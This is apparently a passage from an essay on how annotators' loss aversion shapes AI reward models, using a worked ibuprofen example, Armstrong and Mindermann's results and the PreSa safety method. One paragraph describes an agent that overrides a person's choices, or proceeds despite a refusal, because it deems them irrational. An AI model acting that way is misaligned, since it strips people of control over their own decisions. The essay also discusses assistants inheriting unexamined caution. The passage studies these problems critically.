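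People with normal memories can make similar errors. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 people went through two trials. In one, they held a hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one. They seem to have judged each trial by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignored how long it lasted. People who read descriptions of two such trials side by side almost always choose the shorter, but when they judge the descriptions one at a time, most give answers that favour the longer.

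If people choose more pain because of how they remember it, they may also choose too much caution because of how they imagine a loss. This is a serious objection to respecting every asymmetry in their judgments. Kahneman and colleagues note that people tend to judge outcomes as changes from a reference point, so they think about gaining or losing something instead of what it is like to have it.

But experienced utility is contestable too. Because people adapt, a measure based on feelings might treat a permanent disability as a fairly small harm, a conclusion many people would reject. Kahneman and colleagues accept that choosing experience as the criterion requires a separate value judgment, and that experience isn't the right criterion for every outcome.

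They also deny that their findings support paternalism. They argue that there are better reasons for leaving people's choices alone, such as the value of freedom and the danger of abuses of power. These reasons apply less to Erin's λ than to a patient's decision about her own treatment, because Erin is judging advice for strangers. Some of them may weigh gains more heavily than losses, as a substantial minority did in the Rotterdam gambles.

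### Why more feedback can't decide

Erin's judgments would be the same if she had no loss aversion and believed that the direct answer did 24 units of harm, rather than 12, to each of the 4 people. The direct answer would then really be worth nothing to her, and "correcting" her judgments would introduce an error. This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable account of the person's biases.

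A developer could try to distinguish the two accounts by changing Erin's reference point, as in the experiment with example responses. If her judgments shifted but her view of the facts did not, the extra weight would be loss aversion. The developer still wouldn't know whether she was wrong to be loss averse.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, which matches his bet and ends the hand. Two opposite goals could each explain her call. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want Bob to win, because she is attracted to him, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

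Knowing how Alice reached her decision would help an observer infer what she wants. If she worked it out from the cards, she probably wants the money, and if she went by Bob's manner, she probably wants him to win. But the observer would have to know which process in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob, and that is also a hard problem.

The way round the result is to add normative assumptions. Three of them would bear on Erin's λ:

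- **Wording shouldn't matter.** If Erin changes her verdict when "harms 4 in 100" becomes "leaves 96 in 100 unharmed", at least one verdict is a mistake. The assumption doesn't show which one.
- **Experience is what counts.** Developers could then compare the harm and relief that users report with Erin's weights, but they would have to accept what this implies about adaptation.
- **People are right about their values once they understand the question.** Richelshagen and colleagues relied on something like this when they explained the health weights and asked students to choose.

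The last is probably the most attractive, but people's considered views are not fixed either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Other research found that the order of questions affected what people said about their values.

A wrong assumption is more dangerous in a system that acts on it. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent that regards a person as irrational can expect a higher reward, by its own estimate of what the person wants, by overriding the person's choices. An assistant that treated every refusal as loss aversion would have a reason to go ahead despite the refusal.

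### An explicit cost for harm

Developers can decide openly how much weight to give harm instead of inferring it from a scale. Lipman and colleagues suggest something similar for health. Economists can already remove each person's preference for earlier benefits from the health weights, and policymakers then choose a discount rate for everyone. Economists could also remove loss aversion from the weights and let policymakers decide whether to add a "loss aversion premium" for treatments that prevent a loss of health.

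For the ibuprofen question, developers could collect judgments of helpfulness and harm separately, then add a penalty for each user the answer harms, on top of the 12 units. With a penalty of 3, the direct answer is worth 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36, still more than the other answer. With a penalty of 6, it is worth 0.24, which is less than the other answer. The two are equal at a penalty of 4.5. Erin's λ of 2 is equivalent to a penalty of 12.

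A charge can therefore reproduce the effect of any λ above 1 in this example, but it has two advantages. It applies only to harm, whereas a λ of 2 would also double the penalty for a clumsy sentence that fell below Erin's standard. Doctors, patients or a regulator can also see the number and argue about it. Ethayarajh and colleagues make this kind of choice when they advise giving undesirable outputs more weight to prevent toxic text.

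Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, keep task preferences separate from safety labels when they train simulated robots and cars. People, or a program standing in for them, choose which of two stretches of behaviour did the task better and label each stretch safe or unsafe. The method, PreSa, fits the policy to the preferences as closely as possible while requiring it to agree with the safety labels to a level the developer chooses. If agreement falls below that level, training puts more weight on safety.

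The developer can then see how much reward they give up for safety. In a task where a drone flies in a circle, raising the required level from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered the safety cost from 2.21 to 0.72, where anything up to 1 counts as safe. The reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54.

Gong and colleagues also tested PreSa with human feedback on two simulated driving tasks. They compared it with a policy trained on "general preferences", in which people judged performance and safety together. PreSa drove safely 85 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for the other policy, and had a higher relative task score, 1.0 against 0.91. The safety figures are consistent with 51 and 46 safe drives out of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. PreSa also had more information to learn from, since each pair came with two safety labels as well as a preference. The result is encouraging but weak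 evidence for collecting safety and performance feedback separately.

PreSa still requires judgment. It borrows KTO's curve, and Gong and colleagues link its weights for safe and unsafe behaviour to loss aversion, but they set the balance by hand. They gave the unsafe examples ten times the total weight of the safe ones in one group of tasks, and the safe examples twice the total weight of the unsafe ones in another. A fixed human λ could hardly explain both weightings.

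The safety condition also applies to an average, which can hide rare failures. If developers required that the assistant harm no more than 1 per cent of users on average, it could give the direct ibuprofen answer to a random quarter of them and still comply. The labels also still have the original problem, because a loss-averse annotator may call an answer unsafe sooner than someone else would.

Even so, a separate label for harm can help developers find a better answer. The assistant could first ask whether the user has kidney disease, then give the direct answer to the 96 who don't and the cautious one to the 4 who do. If everyone answered correctly, the average value would be about 0.97, minus a little for the nuisance of being asked. That is higher than the value of either original answer, whether or not harm gets extra weight. The dispute over λ matters most when the assistant can't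 find out who is at risk.

### Four options for a developer

The table compares four things a developer could do with Erin's feedback. The last column assumes that the reward model has learned her judgments accurately and, for the third option, that the developer knows how much benefit and harm she saw.

| Option | What it assumes | How it can fail | Answer to the ibuprofen question |
|---|---|---|---|
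| Ignore the asymmetry | Annotators endorse it, or it is too small to matter | The assistant inherits their mistakes, and nobody notices | Cautious |
| Learn the response thresholds | The distortion lies in how people use the scale | Loss aversion in the evaluation itself stays in the reward | Cautious |
| Import a published λ | The figure fits these annotators and this task, the reference point is known, and the asymmetry is an error | Any of these may be false | Direct |
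| Set an explicit cost | Developers can define harm, recognise it and justify a price | They overlook a kind of harm or choose a bad price | Depends on the price |

Ignoring the asymmetry is reasonable for tasks where a poor answer only wastes time, or where only the order of the responses matters and each annotator ranks them soundly. It is harder to defend for medical advice, because the developer adopts the annotators' caution without knowing whether it comes from a view about harm or a passing reaction.

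Learned thresholds allow for unequal steps on the scale, but fitting them to Erin's grades does not remove her loss aversion.

Using a λ from another study looks the most scientific but can do the most damage. With the 1992 figure of 2.25, the developer would divide the harm Erin perceived, 0.96, by 2.25 and value the direct answer at 0.53. If Erin had no loss aversion and the harm was 24 units per person, the assistant would give an answer worth nothing instead of one worth 0.30. When the ratings come from a language model, the correction may even go in the wrong direction, since most of the models that Marks and Vollberg tested responded more strongly to gains than to losses.

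A developer who wants to respect loss aversion can also make a mistake by multiplying the harm in Erin's judgments by 2.25. Those judgments already reflect her loss aversion, so this would count it twice and value the direct answer at −1.20. Health economists worry about a similar error with time preference, which they call double discounting.

An explicit cost carries the same risk if the helpfulness judgments already include harm. The annotators' instructions therefore have to separate helpfulness from harm, as Gong and colleagues did when they asked people to compare how well each car completed its task and to label safety in a separate round. Developers can check whether the separation worked by comparing answers that differ only in a harmful detail. If annotators still rate the harmful answer as much less helpful, the reward already penalizes some of the harm, and the explicit cost should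 be smaller.
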